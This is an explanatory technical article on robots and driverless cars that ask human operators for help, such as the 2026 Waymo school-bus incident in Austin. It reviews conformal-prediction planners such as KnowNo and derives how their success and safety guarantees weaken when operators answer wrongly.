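# Unreliable human operators in robots that escalate decisions to people

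## What happens when a robot escalates a decision to a person?

Robots that work among people, on roads or in unfamiliar buildings meet situations that their software cannot resolve. One common remedy is for the robot to stop and ask a person, called the operator, who may be next to the robot or at a screen in another state. Handing over a decision or control in this way is called escalation. It is useful because people still handle many unusual situations better than software does. But it also makes the operator part of the safety system, and operators sometimes misread images, reply late or press the wrong button.

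On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came upon a school bus picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the opposite side of an undivided road, in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The events that followed were captured on video and are described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed the bus before the reply came. An operator in Novi, Michigan,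 answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

The NTSB released these preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 without a probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case as open on 20 April. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave the inquiry's length as 12 to 14 months, while the safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24. The findings give no reason for the "No", which could have come from a poor camera view, a hurried glance, a misread question or a slip of the mouse.

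Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo traced a run of such events in the autumn of 2025 to its software. A car would yield to the bus, then calculate that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again. Waymo knew of 12 citations tied to this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the events on East Oltorf Street. The update changed how the cars reason about right of way, so it could not stop an operator from giving a wrong answer. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied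 that it had received no citations since March. The query is meant to establish the causes, so we don't yet know how many of the later events depended on a person's reply.

### From doubt to action

An escalation begins when the robot detects that it is in doubt. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) describes two ways to build this. The robot can watch for particular events, such as the loss of sensor data or a failure to find a motion plan, or it can continuously measure its own performance and compare the result with a threshold that the designer sets by experiment. Neither method catches an error that the robot has no internal sign of. The paper gives the example of a laser scanner that does not register a transparent obstacle. The robot then detects no problem and does not escalate. The bus passings of autumn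 2025 look similar, in that the software made the wrong decision without escalating it. In January, the car did detect its doubt, and it stopped and asked for help.

The robot must then turn its doubt into a question. The Austin prompt joined two conditions, that the object was a school bus and that its signals were active. "No" was the correct reply if either condition failed, so it did not show which one the operator had rejected. The prompt also read as a factual question, but the car used the answer as permission to move. An operator who believes they are labelling a picture may take less care than one who knows the car will act on their answer. It is unknown whether this happened in Novi, but the design of the question creates the risk with any operator.

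When a robot escalates a decision, the system or a simple queue chooses who receives it. In their framework, Sidaoui and colleagues explicitly assume that the human is "both ready to assist and capable" when the robot asks. That assumption can fail in a real control room, where the request may go to someone who is busy, new to the job or unfamiliar with the kind of scene on the screen.

The operator reaches an answer in several steps. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) simplifies a standard model of human information processing to sensing, planning and acting. An operator can miss the stop arm on the monitor, see it but draw the wrong conclusion, or draw the right conclusion but click the wrong box. The equipment adds errors too, because software at the operator's desk may modify the sensor data before the monitor displays them,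 and a wireless network has to carry all the data in both directions. The street can also change while the robot waits. In Austin, at least one more car went by between the prompt and the reply.

The robot then acts on the reply. It could check the reply against its own sensor data before moving, but that safeguard has its own difficulties. The car in Austin resumed its trip while the stop arms were still extended.

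If no usable answer arrives, the robot needs a fallback, which for a driverless car is usually a safe stop. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes best practices for automated vehicles, says remote assistance complements this ability, which the vehicle must have anyway. Sidaoui and colleagues ask designers to choose a "no-response" strategy for each task in advance. Their options are to wait, ask again, work on another task in the meantime, or wait for a set time and then treat the decision as approved or as declined. A robot that treats silence as approval can carry out an unsafe action that no person has looked at. Treating silence as refusal is safer where the robot can safely stay still, which is generally true of a car that has stopped for a school bus but less so of one on a railway crossing.

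### Advice, control and help on the spot

How much an operator's mistake can affect the robot depends on what the operator is allowed to do. The usual definitions come from SAE (2021), the engineering association that sets the vocabulary of driving automation. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still does all of its own driving. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

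A remote driver's errors affect the vehicle's motion almost directly, and a delay in the video feed makes every correction late. With remote assistance, the vehicle still watches for obstacles and can brake. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, an operator in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. This was remote assistance because the car did the driving.

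Advice from a remote assistant can cause harm. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If the bag held something solid, the same procedure would end in a collision. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. The Novi reply arguably respects that limit, as nobody had to seize control in an instant, but it undid a correct stop. Some researchers have proposed a separate category, remote intervention, for acts such as releasing a vehicle to continue, ordering a safe stop or switching the automation off. Shi and colleagues report this proposal alongside others, and their review finds that the field uses the same terms for different tasks. The Austin reply took the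 form of information but had the effect of releasing the vehicle, so the label alone does not show how much depended on it.

On-site help comes from a person near the robot, such as a warehouse worker who walks over to a stalled machine. That person sees the scene directly and can often remove the obstacle, but may have other work to do, lack training, and be within the robot's reach. SAE describes a driver who stands outside a car, holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, and lets go when a dog runs into its path. SAE classifies this as remote driving because the person is not in the driver's seat. For the study of errors, it is closer to on-site help, because the person sees the scene directly and there is no network between them and the car.

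In all these arrangements, the person can also initiate contact. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, calls an intervention human-gated when a supervising person decides when it happens, and robot-gated when the system decides. In HG-DAgger, a human-gated method from the survey, a driver watches the automation and takes over in unsafe states. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-gated method, requests help when the current state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a budget of human interventions. Waiting for the robot to ask demands less of a person's attention than constant watching, but it misses every failure that the robot does not detect.

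In a jigsaw-puzzle experiment by Sidaoui and colleagues, the robot could ask for help and the supervisor could also step in unasked. This combination outperformed both full autonomy and help on request alone. They call the evidence preliminary, and a jigsaw puzzle is a forgiving task. Still, the result fits the expectation that a person watching the robot catches some errors it would never escalate.

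The operator error rate, e, is the probability that the operator answers wrongly, given that the robot escalated and a correct answer was available. It does not include cases where a supervisor overlooks a failing robot, which is a different error and is better counted separately. The help rate, h, is the share of cases in which the robot escalates.

### Bad answers

A wrong approval permits an unsafe action. The Austin operator's reply of "No" was a wrong approval because the car took it as permission to proceed. A wrong refusal blocks a safe action. If the bus had switched off its signals and the operator had insisted they were on, the car would have waited in the road unnecessarily. Such delays waste time and frustrate people, and they are occasionally dangerous, for example if the robot is blocking an ambulance.

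Counting wrong approvals and wrong refusals together hides most of what matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet escalates 1,000 decisions, and that going ahead would be unsafe in 100 of them. Two operators each handle all 1,000 decisions and make 20 mistakes, so e is 2 percent for both. The first operator's mistakes are all wrong approvals, so robots are allowed to go ahead in 20 of the 100 unsafe cases. The second operator's mistakes are all wrong refusals, so robots wait unnecessarily 20 times. A safety engineer would not consider the two operators equally reliable, even though e is the same for both.

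An answer that isn't false can also fail because it is late or uninformative. A late answer arrives after the robot needed it or after the scene has changed. For example, an operator might clear a car to go based on an image several seconds old. If a child has since stepped off the kerb, an approval that was right when the operator gave it is wrong when the car acts on it. An uninformative answer doesn't help the robot narrow its options. "I can't tell" does little harm if the robot then uses its fallback. An ambiguous answer that seems definite is worse, because the robot has no sign that anything is missing.

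### Guarantees and the models behind them

Engineers who want more than a good track record look for a safety guarantee, which is a proven bound on the probability of a bad outcome: if assumptions A hold, then P(bad outcome) ≤ δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. Some proofs go further and rule out the bad outcome in every possible run of the model. Wan and colleagues observe that formal methods give strong guarantees only where the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumed dynamics accurately represent the task. One of the assumptions may be that the operator answers correctly. If that is false, the proof is still valid, but its guarantee no longer applies to the real robot.

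It also matters whether δ limits the chance of error for each decision or for a whole series of decisions. A bound of 1 percent per decision allows a chance of roughly 40 percent that at least one of 50 independent decisions goes wrong.

Proving such a bound requires a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, most commonly a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the robot's available actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Usually it also assigns a reward or penalty to what happens. The robot knows the current state, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. For a car in front of a school bus, a minimal MDP has the states "signals on", "signals off" and "past the bus", and the actions "wait" and "go". If the signals, once on, go off with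 probability 0.3 in each ten-second step, the car will wait about 33 seconds on average. The best strategy in this example is obviously to wait while the signals are on and then go.

The car in Austin asked its question because it was not sure which state it was in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case, in which part of the state is hidden. The robot holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and revises it as observations come in. An operator's reply is one such observation. Suppose the car starts out 90 percent sure that the signals are on, and the operator gives the wrong reply 5 percent of the time, whether they are on or off. After a "No", Bayes' rule puts the probability that the signals are on at (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 32 percent, which is too high for the car to drive on. A car that treats the operator as infallible would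 put it at zero and go. If tiredness raises the operator's error rate to 20 percent, the same "No" leaves the probability at about 69 percent. The car cannot directly observe whether an operator in a control room is tired, so the operator's condition is also a hidden part of the state.

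## What do current guarantees assume about the person who answers?

A car can allow for a 5 percent chance that its operator's reply is wrong, and stay put while too much doubt remains. In 2023, researchers began to prove guarantees for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, but these guarantees assume that the operator is always right. This work began with KnowNo ("know when you don't know"), which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*.

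In KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's next step. Such models can be confidently wrong, and instructions are often ambiguous. If someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, a robot that guesses might start a fire. KnowNo gives the robot a rule for when to ask a person for help, along with a proof that it will complete at least a chosen share of its tasks, say 85 percent. The proof assumes that the person answers every question correctly.

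### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, then generates four options for the next step. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, labels it A to E and prompts the model to choose the correct letter. Language models assign a probability to every candidate for the next piece of text, so the probabilities of the five letters can serve as scores for the five options. Scoring letters instead of full plans also removes a bias against long plans, since a longer sentence tends to have a lower probability even when the plan is good.

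These scores aren't trustworthy as probabilities. A model may give an option 0.9 and be right much less often than that. Ren and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to work out how low a score can be before it is safe to drop the option. They collect N example scenarios, called the calibration set, and label the correct option in each. For example i, they calculate

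κᵢ = 1 − (the model's score for the correct option),

so κᵢ is large when the model thought little of the right answer. If the designer tolerates a failure rate of ε, the cut-off q̂ is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N empirical quantile of these values. In plain terms, the designer sorts the N values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set then contains every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

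Suppose there are nine calibration examples, and the model gave the correct option scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the values of κ are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q̂ = 0.70 and an option needs a score of at least 0.30 to enter the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.37, both enter the set and the robot asks. If one option has 0.88, it is alone in the set and the robot acts without asking. A stricter ε of 0.1 moves the position to 9 and lowers the minimum score to 0.10, so more options enter the set and the robot asks more often. With ε = 0.05, the position is 10, but there are only nine values, so nine examples are too few to support a 95 percent guarantee.

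The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine examples, its κ is equally likely to land in any of the ten places when all ten values are ranked. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the correct option is in the set. This probability is called the coverage, and the reasoning holds even if the model's scores are poor. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had a marked bias towards the letters D and E, the correct option was still available often enough to meet the 85 percent target. But the robot had to ask in 86 percent of cases, up from 67 percent.

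A calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter internal ε, chosen so that the guarantee holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For a target of 85 percent, this means calibrating for about 89 percent.

### Where the proof uses the person

The single-step guarantee says that, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set (δ is 0.01 in the experiments), the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks from the same source. The proof is short. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the correct option among others, the robot asks, and the person picks the correct one. The robot fails only if the correct option is missing, and conformal prediction limits the chance of that to ε. Hence

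P(success) = P(correct option in the set) × 1 ≥ 1 − ε.

The 1 in the middle is the probability that the correct action follows once the correct option is in the set. Ren and colleagues explicitly set it to 1 under "the assumption of accurate human help", and any smaller value would weaken the bound. They also assume that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

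The person has to do more than pick from a list. If the correct choice is "an option not listed here", they have to supply the right action themselves. If the correct option is missing from the set, they are supposed to halt the robot. This may be the hardest part of the job, because they have to reject every suggestion when two or three look plausible. Someone who settles for the closest one approves a wrong action. The operator error rate e doesn't include this mistake, because it only covers cases where a correct answer was available.

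The halt rule does not change the guaranteed success rate, since a halted task counts as a failure, but it matters for safety because it turns some failures into harmless stops. A target of 85 percent allows 15 percent of tasks to fail, and the theorem does not limit how many of those failures are wrong actions rather than halts. If the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking, so the person cannot halt it.

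Accurate help is a fairly mild assumption when the robot asks which drawer the Coke should go in, and a strong one for the school bus question in Austin. Many of KnowNo's questions, including the drawer one, are about what the user wants. The user is the authority on that, so the remaining errors are slips and misunderstandings. The microwave question also depends on a fact, that metal is unsafe in a microwave. The Austin question was entirely about facts, and the operator had to judge them through a camera from another state.

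The method also relies on people earlier, when someone labels the calibration set. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, and they expect future users to supply their true intentions at this stage. The coverage guarantee applies to the option the labeller would mark as correct. If a labeller makes random mistakes, the model will usually have given the marked option a low score, which raises q̂ and makes the robot ask for help more often. Mistakes the labeller shares with the model are worse, because they make the model look more accurate than it is and so the robot asks too rarely.

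### Experiments with perfect answers

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. They made the instructions vague in one of three ways: unusual names for objects, loose quantities such as "a few", or loose positions such as "next to". They ran each method for 200 trials per kind of vagueness, and KnowNo stayed closest overall to the 85 percent target. It asked for help in 18 percent of cases with unusual names, 69 percent with loose positions and 79 percent with loose quantities.

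The next experiments used real robots. The table shows the share of trials with a correct plan, the share in which the robot also finished the task, and how often it asked for help.

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task finished | Finished with no help allowed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three toy foods by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
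| Fetching, storing and discarding items in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because its movements succeeded only about 86 percent of the time. In another test, with two arms and only ambiguous instructions, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. A simpler method adds options in order of score until their total reaches a set level. At the same rate of correct plans, this method asked for help in 72 percent of the sorting steps and 81 percent of the kitchen trials, so calibration reduced the number of questions.

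Each scenario in these experiments had a fixed goal, and Ren and colleagues write that they "assume that the human faithfully provides help". For the sorting task, they simulated a person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts and Skittles, and told the language model only some of these tastes. The results therefore support the coverage calculation but provide no evidence about human accuracy. The sorting robot relied heavily on the help, finishing 74 percent of its tasks with it and 38 percent without it. Ren and colleagues list the assumption of faithful help among the method's limitations and suggest human error as a subject for future work.

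### Tasks with several steps

The ranking argument holds only if each new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples. This condition fails in longer tasks, because the robot's action at one step changes what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. Each example is a sequence of scenes with the correct action for each, and its score is the lowest that the model gave to any of the correct actions. If the three correct actions in a task scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task scores 0.4. The same formula gives a cut-off, which the robot applies at every step. The lowest score in a sequence meets the cut-off exactly when all the scores do, so with probability at least 1 − ε the correct action is in the set at every step. This is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability for each decision separately.

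In the calibration sequences, every scene follows from correct actions at all the earlier steps. A wrong answer from the operator takes the robot into a scene that the calibration set does not represent, a problem called distribution shift. If there is only one correct plan, the task has already failed, so the later steps can't lower the success rate further. They can still do damage, because the robot may now be confident and wrong, and act without asking, at a rate that the calibration does not limit.

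The assumption becomes stricter still when several actions are acceptable, as when a user wants a soda and would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. Any acceptable choice will do in a single-step task, but the proof for longer tasks follows a single path, on which the robot always takes the acceptable action that the model scored highest. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in order of score and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. A user who picks Sprite when Coke ranked higher has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense, but the proof no longer covers the rest of the task.

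### How later methods handle the premise

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the approach to teams. In its system, S-ATLAS, robots choose actions in turn, each with its own prediction set. If a robot's set contains more than one option, it can first have the team choose again in a different order. If that doesn't help, it asks a person, who picks an action or halts the operation. The proof that the team completes its missions at the promised rate has the same structure as KnowNo's and relies on the same premise. Wang and colleagues warn that if users do not "faithfully provide help", the robots may face a distribution shift, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions.

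Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with teams of up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 percent, the plans were correct 94.6 percent of the time, and the robots needed help with 4.4 percent of decisions. At a target of 95 percent, they needed help with 8.1 percent. These rates are lower than KnowNo's, but they are per decision, and a mission includes a decision for every robot at every time step. At 4.4 percent, a mission with 100 decisions would involve four or five questions on average, and the proof requires a correct answer to each of them. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker language model, the robots needed help with 25 percent of decisions at the 90 percent target.

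Another way to reduce the load on the person is to have software look for an alternative first, as in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The robot's mission is a set of smaller jobs linked by logical rules, such as delivering a drink or an apple before a pen. If the language model is uncertain about how to deliver the drink, a rule-based planner looks for another job that would advance the mission, such as delivering the apple. The robot asks a person only if there is no alternative.

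In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to improve the robot's questions. Their language model retrieves worked examples of similar tasks, with explanations of which choices were valid and why, before it scores the options. They tested this with GPT-4 on kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, at a target of 85 percent. Their method asked for help in 63 percent of cases, compared with 77.5 percent for KnowNo. The difference was largest for perfectly clear instructions, where KnowNo asked needlessly 51 percent of the time and their method did so 6 percent of the time.

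These scores don't depend on the person's answer. Liang and colleagues count a case as a success if the prediction set contains what the user intended, so a success rate of 87.5 percent means that a perfect operator could have chosen correctly in 87.5 percent of cases. They also measured how often the set includes a potentially unsafe option, which matters a lot when operators are imperfect. This happened in 7 percent of cases with KnowNo and 3 percent with introspective planning. An unsafe option is harmless if the operator always answers accurately, but a tired or hurried operator might approve it. A success rate based on coverage alone would not reflect this risk.

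*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest in limiting how much the robot depends on the person. The robot predicts what a nearby person might intend to do or want done, works out its best action for each possibility, and asks only if those actions differ. For example, it doesn't ask whether a carrot belongs with "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin.

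Their calibration also controls two risks: the chance that the best action is missing from the set, and the help rate h, which is the chance that the set holds more than one action. The designer picks a limit for each, α₁ and α₂. The procedure then tries many combinations of the score threshold and a setting that controls how spread out the model's scores are, and keeps those that pass a statistical test for both limits on the calibration data. If the designer sets both limits very low, there may be no combination that passes, because the predictor isn't good enough to meet both.

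In a simulation where a robot car and a human-driven car had to avoid meeting in a narrow hallway, the robot asked for help in 27 percent of trials with the method and 58 percent with KnowNo, at nearly the same success rate (86 and 87 percent). Better predictors lowered the help rate further, to 4 percent with one model and to zero with another that made no errors. The reductions were smaller on real robots. When a robot arm sorted household objects, the help rate per task fell from 98 to 87 percent.

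A cap on h limits how often an operator's error can matter, but the method still treats each answer as correct. Lidard and colleagues allow for distribution shift in longer tasks. A robot that acts wrongly on its own, which happens in at most a share α₁ of tasks, may drift into situations that the calibration didn't cover, so they add α₁ to the bound on every other risk. For example, to promise a help rate of at most 30 percent with α₁ at 15 percent, the designer has to calibrate for a help rate of 15 percent. A wrong answer from a person could cause the same drift, but they leave this out of the calculation because they assume that the robot "cannot take a suboptimal action if it asks for help". They acknowledge that this requires people who can put their intentions into words and give meaningful clarifications, and they leave uncooperative people to future work.

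## What remains of a guarantee when the person can be wrong?

KnowNo's proof assumes that an escalated decision turns out right with probability 1. A lower, more realistic probability weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it. How much remains depends on how often the robot asks for help and how often the operator errs. The corrected bound here is newly derived from the premises of Ren and colleagues and is not a published result.

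### The corrected bound

Take a task with a single decision. The task fails if the correct option is missing from the prediction set, which happens with probability at most ε. It also fails if the correct option is in the set along with others, the robot asks, and the operator answers wrongly. The robot asks in a share h of all cases, and the operator errs in a share e of those where the correct option was available, so the probability of this is at most h·e. Subtracting both gives

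P(success) ≥ 1 − ε − h·e.

With ε = 0.15, h = 0.4 and e = 0.1, the robot completes at least 81 percent of its tasks, down from 85. If nothing is known about the operator, the only safe assumption is e = 1, and the bound drops to 45 percent, which counts only the tasks the robot gets right without asking anyone.

The derivation doesn't require the operator's errors to be independent of the model's. People may well struggle with the same scenes as the model, but e already includes this effect because it is averaged over the cases that the robot escalates. The bound is slightly pessimistic because h also includes questions whose list lacks the correct option, and these are already included in ε as failures. If they make up 0.1 of the 0.4, an operator's error can only cause a new failure in the other 0.3, and the bound rises to 0.82.

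When operators can err, a weaker language model weakens the guarantee because the robot asks for help more often. The kitchen robot's help rates were 67 percent with PaLM 2 and 86 percent with GPT-3.5, so an e of 0.1 gives corrected bounds of about 78 and 76 percent. The same correction applies to newer planners that keep KnowNo's construction, such as *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model but relies on Ren and colleagues' proof.

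These help rates are measured, but a strict guarantee requires a proven upper limit on h, which the method of Lidard and colleagues supplies. With its caps set at 0.30 for the help rate and 0.15 for the probability that the best action is missing, a single-step task succeeds with probability at least 0.85 − 0.30e. That lower bound is 0.82 if the operator's error rate e is 0.1, but e is still unknown.

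These figures are averages over cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that KnowNo's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average but not necessarily for each kind of situation. A robot whose sets contain the correct option 88 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at night still meets an 85 percent target if only a tenth of its work is at night. If its operators also see less on a dark video feed, the robot's sets and the operators' answers both get worse at night, and the average does not show this.

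### When more caution lowers the bound

A designer who wants a more reliable robot would normally lower ε, but the robot then asks more often, and more of the outcome depends on the operator. Suppose that cutting ε from 0.15 to 0.05 raises h from 0.3 to 0.8. The bound changes from 0.85 − 0.3e to 0.95 − 0.8e, and the two are equal at e = 0.2. With an operator who errs 10 percent of the time, the stricter setting raises the bound from 0.82 to 0.87. With one who errs 30 percent of the time, it lowers the bound from 0.76 to 0.71. In general, a stricter setting pays only if

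e < (reduction in ε) / (increase in h).

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar trade-off in simulations of people who classify things with the help of software. The software narrows the possible labels to a prediction set, and the person must choose from it. A set with one label leaves no choice, much like a robot that acts without asking. As the researchers let the sets miss the correct label more often, accuracy first rose, because smaller sets are easier to choose from, and then fell, because the correct label was missing too often. The more skilled the simulated person, the larger the sets at the best setting. Likewise, a cautious robot is worthwhile only if its operator is good.

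In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) found that real people were also less accurate with longer lists, except on the easiest images. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants, who sorted 1,200 images into 16 categories. They showed every image with every list the software could produce at any setting, and compared accuracy on images of similar difficulty.

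A designer therefore cannot assume that e stays the same from one setting to another. Suppose that longer lists raise e from 0.12 to 0.18 in the example above. The bound then falls from 0.814 to 0.806, so the extra caution does harm even though both error rates are below 0.2. A stricter setting can also lower e, because the robot starts to ask about cases it used to handle alone, many of which are probably easy for a person. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so the designer has to measure e again at the new setting.

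The lists can still be helpful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people make good use of them, which it notes earlier work had only assumed. But people can do better with the lists than without them and still have a substantial error rate.

### Completing the task and staying safe

The bound concerns whether the robot completes its task. A failed task can be harmless, as when the operator halts a kitchen robot and the bowl stays on the counter. There are three routes to an unsafe action:

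- The set contains a single option, which is wrong and unsafe, and the robot carries it out without asking.
- The set contains several options but not the correct one. The robot asks, and the operator approves an unsafe option when they should have halted the robot.
- The set contains the correct option and others. The robot asks, and the operator picks an unsafe one.

The Austin reply resembles the last of these, because the correct answer to the car's question was available and the operator gave the wrong one.

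To put numbers on this, split ε into ε₁, the probability that the robot acts alone on a wrong option, and ε₂, the probability that it asks with the correct option missing. Let a be the probability that the operator approves something unsafe when the correct option is missing, and u the probability that they do so when it is present. Then

P(unsafe action) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂·a + h·u.

The value of u can be much lower than e, because some errors are harmless, such as a needless halt.

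Suppose ε₁ is 0.05, ε₂ is 0.10, h is 0.4 and u is 0.02. The probability of an unsafe action stays below 7 percent with an operator who nearly always rejects a bad list (a = 0.1), but can reach almost 15 percent with one who usually settles for the closest option (a = 0.9). If e is 0.1 for both operators, they have the same completion bound, 0.81. Conformal prediction does not help distinguish these cases because it limits only the sum of ε₁ and ε₂, not a.

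An operator who halts the robot at every question has an e of 1, which lowers the completion bound to 0.45. But this operator never approves anything unsafe, so if halting is safe, the only remaining risk is ε₁.

The form of the question also affects completion and safety differently. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared requiring participants to choose from the list with giving them an extra "Other" option that let them pick any label. Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at every setting worth considering. That is a good reason to remove "Other" from a labelling task. On a robot, removing it would force the operator to approve a wrong action whenever the correct one is missing from the list. Straitouri and colleagues, who also favour forced choice, add that experts may still need a way to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

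When Lidard and colleagues' robot asks for help, the person states what they actually intend, and the robot acts on that even if it had not predicted that intention. A correct answer can therefore lead to success in a case that KnowNo would count as failed. This approach also makes the operator responsible for more, because they have to produce the right answer without seeing it on a list.

### Tasks with several steps

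In a longer task, KnowNo's calibration makes it likely that the correct action is in the set at every step, provided that all earlier actions were correct. An operator's error can break this chain at any question. Let fₜ be the probability that the operator makes their first error at step t. A task has at most one first error, so these probabilities can be added without counting any task twice:

P(success) ≥ 1 − ε − (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T),

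where T is the number of steps. Each fₜ is at most hₜ·eₜ. Here hₜ is the probability that the robot reaches step t without a mistake and asks there, and eₜ is the operator's error rate on those questions. If eₜ never exceeds e, the total loss is at most e times the average number of questions per task.

The number of questions per task matters more than the help rate per decision. Ren and colleagues' food-sorting robot asked for help at 58 percent of its steps. It sorted three items per task, one at each step, so it asked about 1.7 questions per task. At an operator error rate of 5 percent, the guarantee falls from the 75 percent target to about 66 percent.

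For the multi-robot planner S-ATLAS, a mission with 100 decisions would involve 4.4 questions on average at the 90 percent target and 8.1 at the 95 percent target. If operators err 5 percent of the time, the bound is 68 percent for the 90 percent target and about 55 percent for the 95 percent target. The 95 percent target gives the better bound only if operators err less than about 1.4 percent of the time.

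The formula treats a task as failed from the first wrong answer. This can overcount failures, since the robot or operator may notice the mistake and undo it, but the calibration gives no reason to assume they will. A wrong answer also ends the coverage guarantee, which holds only for cases that are exchangeable (statistically interchangeable) with the calibration examples, all of which follow from correct actions. If the operator chooses the metal bowl, the next scene has a metal bowl in the microwave, and the calibration examples include no scenes like it. The model may give the correct next step, taking the bowl out, a very low score. The prediction set may then contain only "start the microwave", and the robot will not ask again.

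Any other guarantee that depends on the calibration also weakens. Lidard and colleagues' bounds on other risks already include an allowance for wrong autonomous actions. A fallible operator requires a second allowance, equal to the probability that the operator makes at least one error during a task. If that probability is 5 percent, a guaranteed help rate of at most 30 percent becomes at most 35 percent.

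### Measuring the operator's error rate

Testing operators on a random sample of the robot's decisions would usually underestimate e. The robot escalates when its model is uncertain, often because of poor light, odd objects or vague instructions, which also confuse people. Suppose an operator errs on 1 percent of ordinary cases and 15 percent of hard ones. If 5 percent of all cases are hard, a random test would give an error rate of 1.7 percent. If 60 percent of escalated cases are hard, the bound should use 9.4 percent. Questions about the user's own wishes are an exception, because a scene that leaves the model uncertain may be clear to the person who gave the instruction.

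The number of trials needed depends on how low an error rate the designer wants to show. If the true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for e gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n. So 30 trials without an error show that e is probably below 10 percent, and it takes about 300 to show that it is probably below 1 percent. One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

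Only escalated cases with a correct answer available count towards *n*. At a help rate of 0.4, a robot has to work through at least 750 cases to produce 300 questions. At a rate of 0.044, it needs about 6,800. Someone also has to establish the right answer to every question independently of the operator. Wrong approvals are even harder to measure, because they can occur only when going ahead would be unsafe. If that is true of a tenth of the escalated cases, collecting 300 of them takes 3,000 questions. Estimating *a* requires further trials with the correct option deliberately left off the list.

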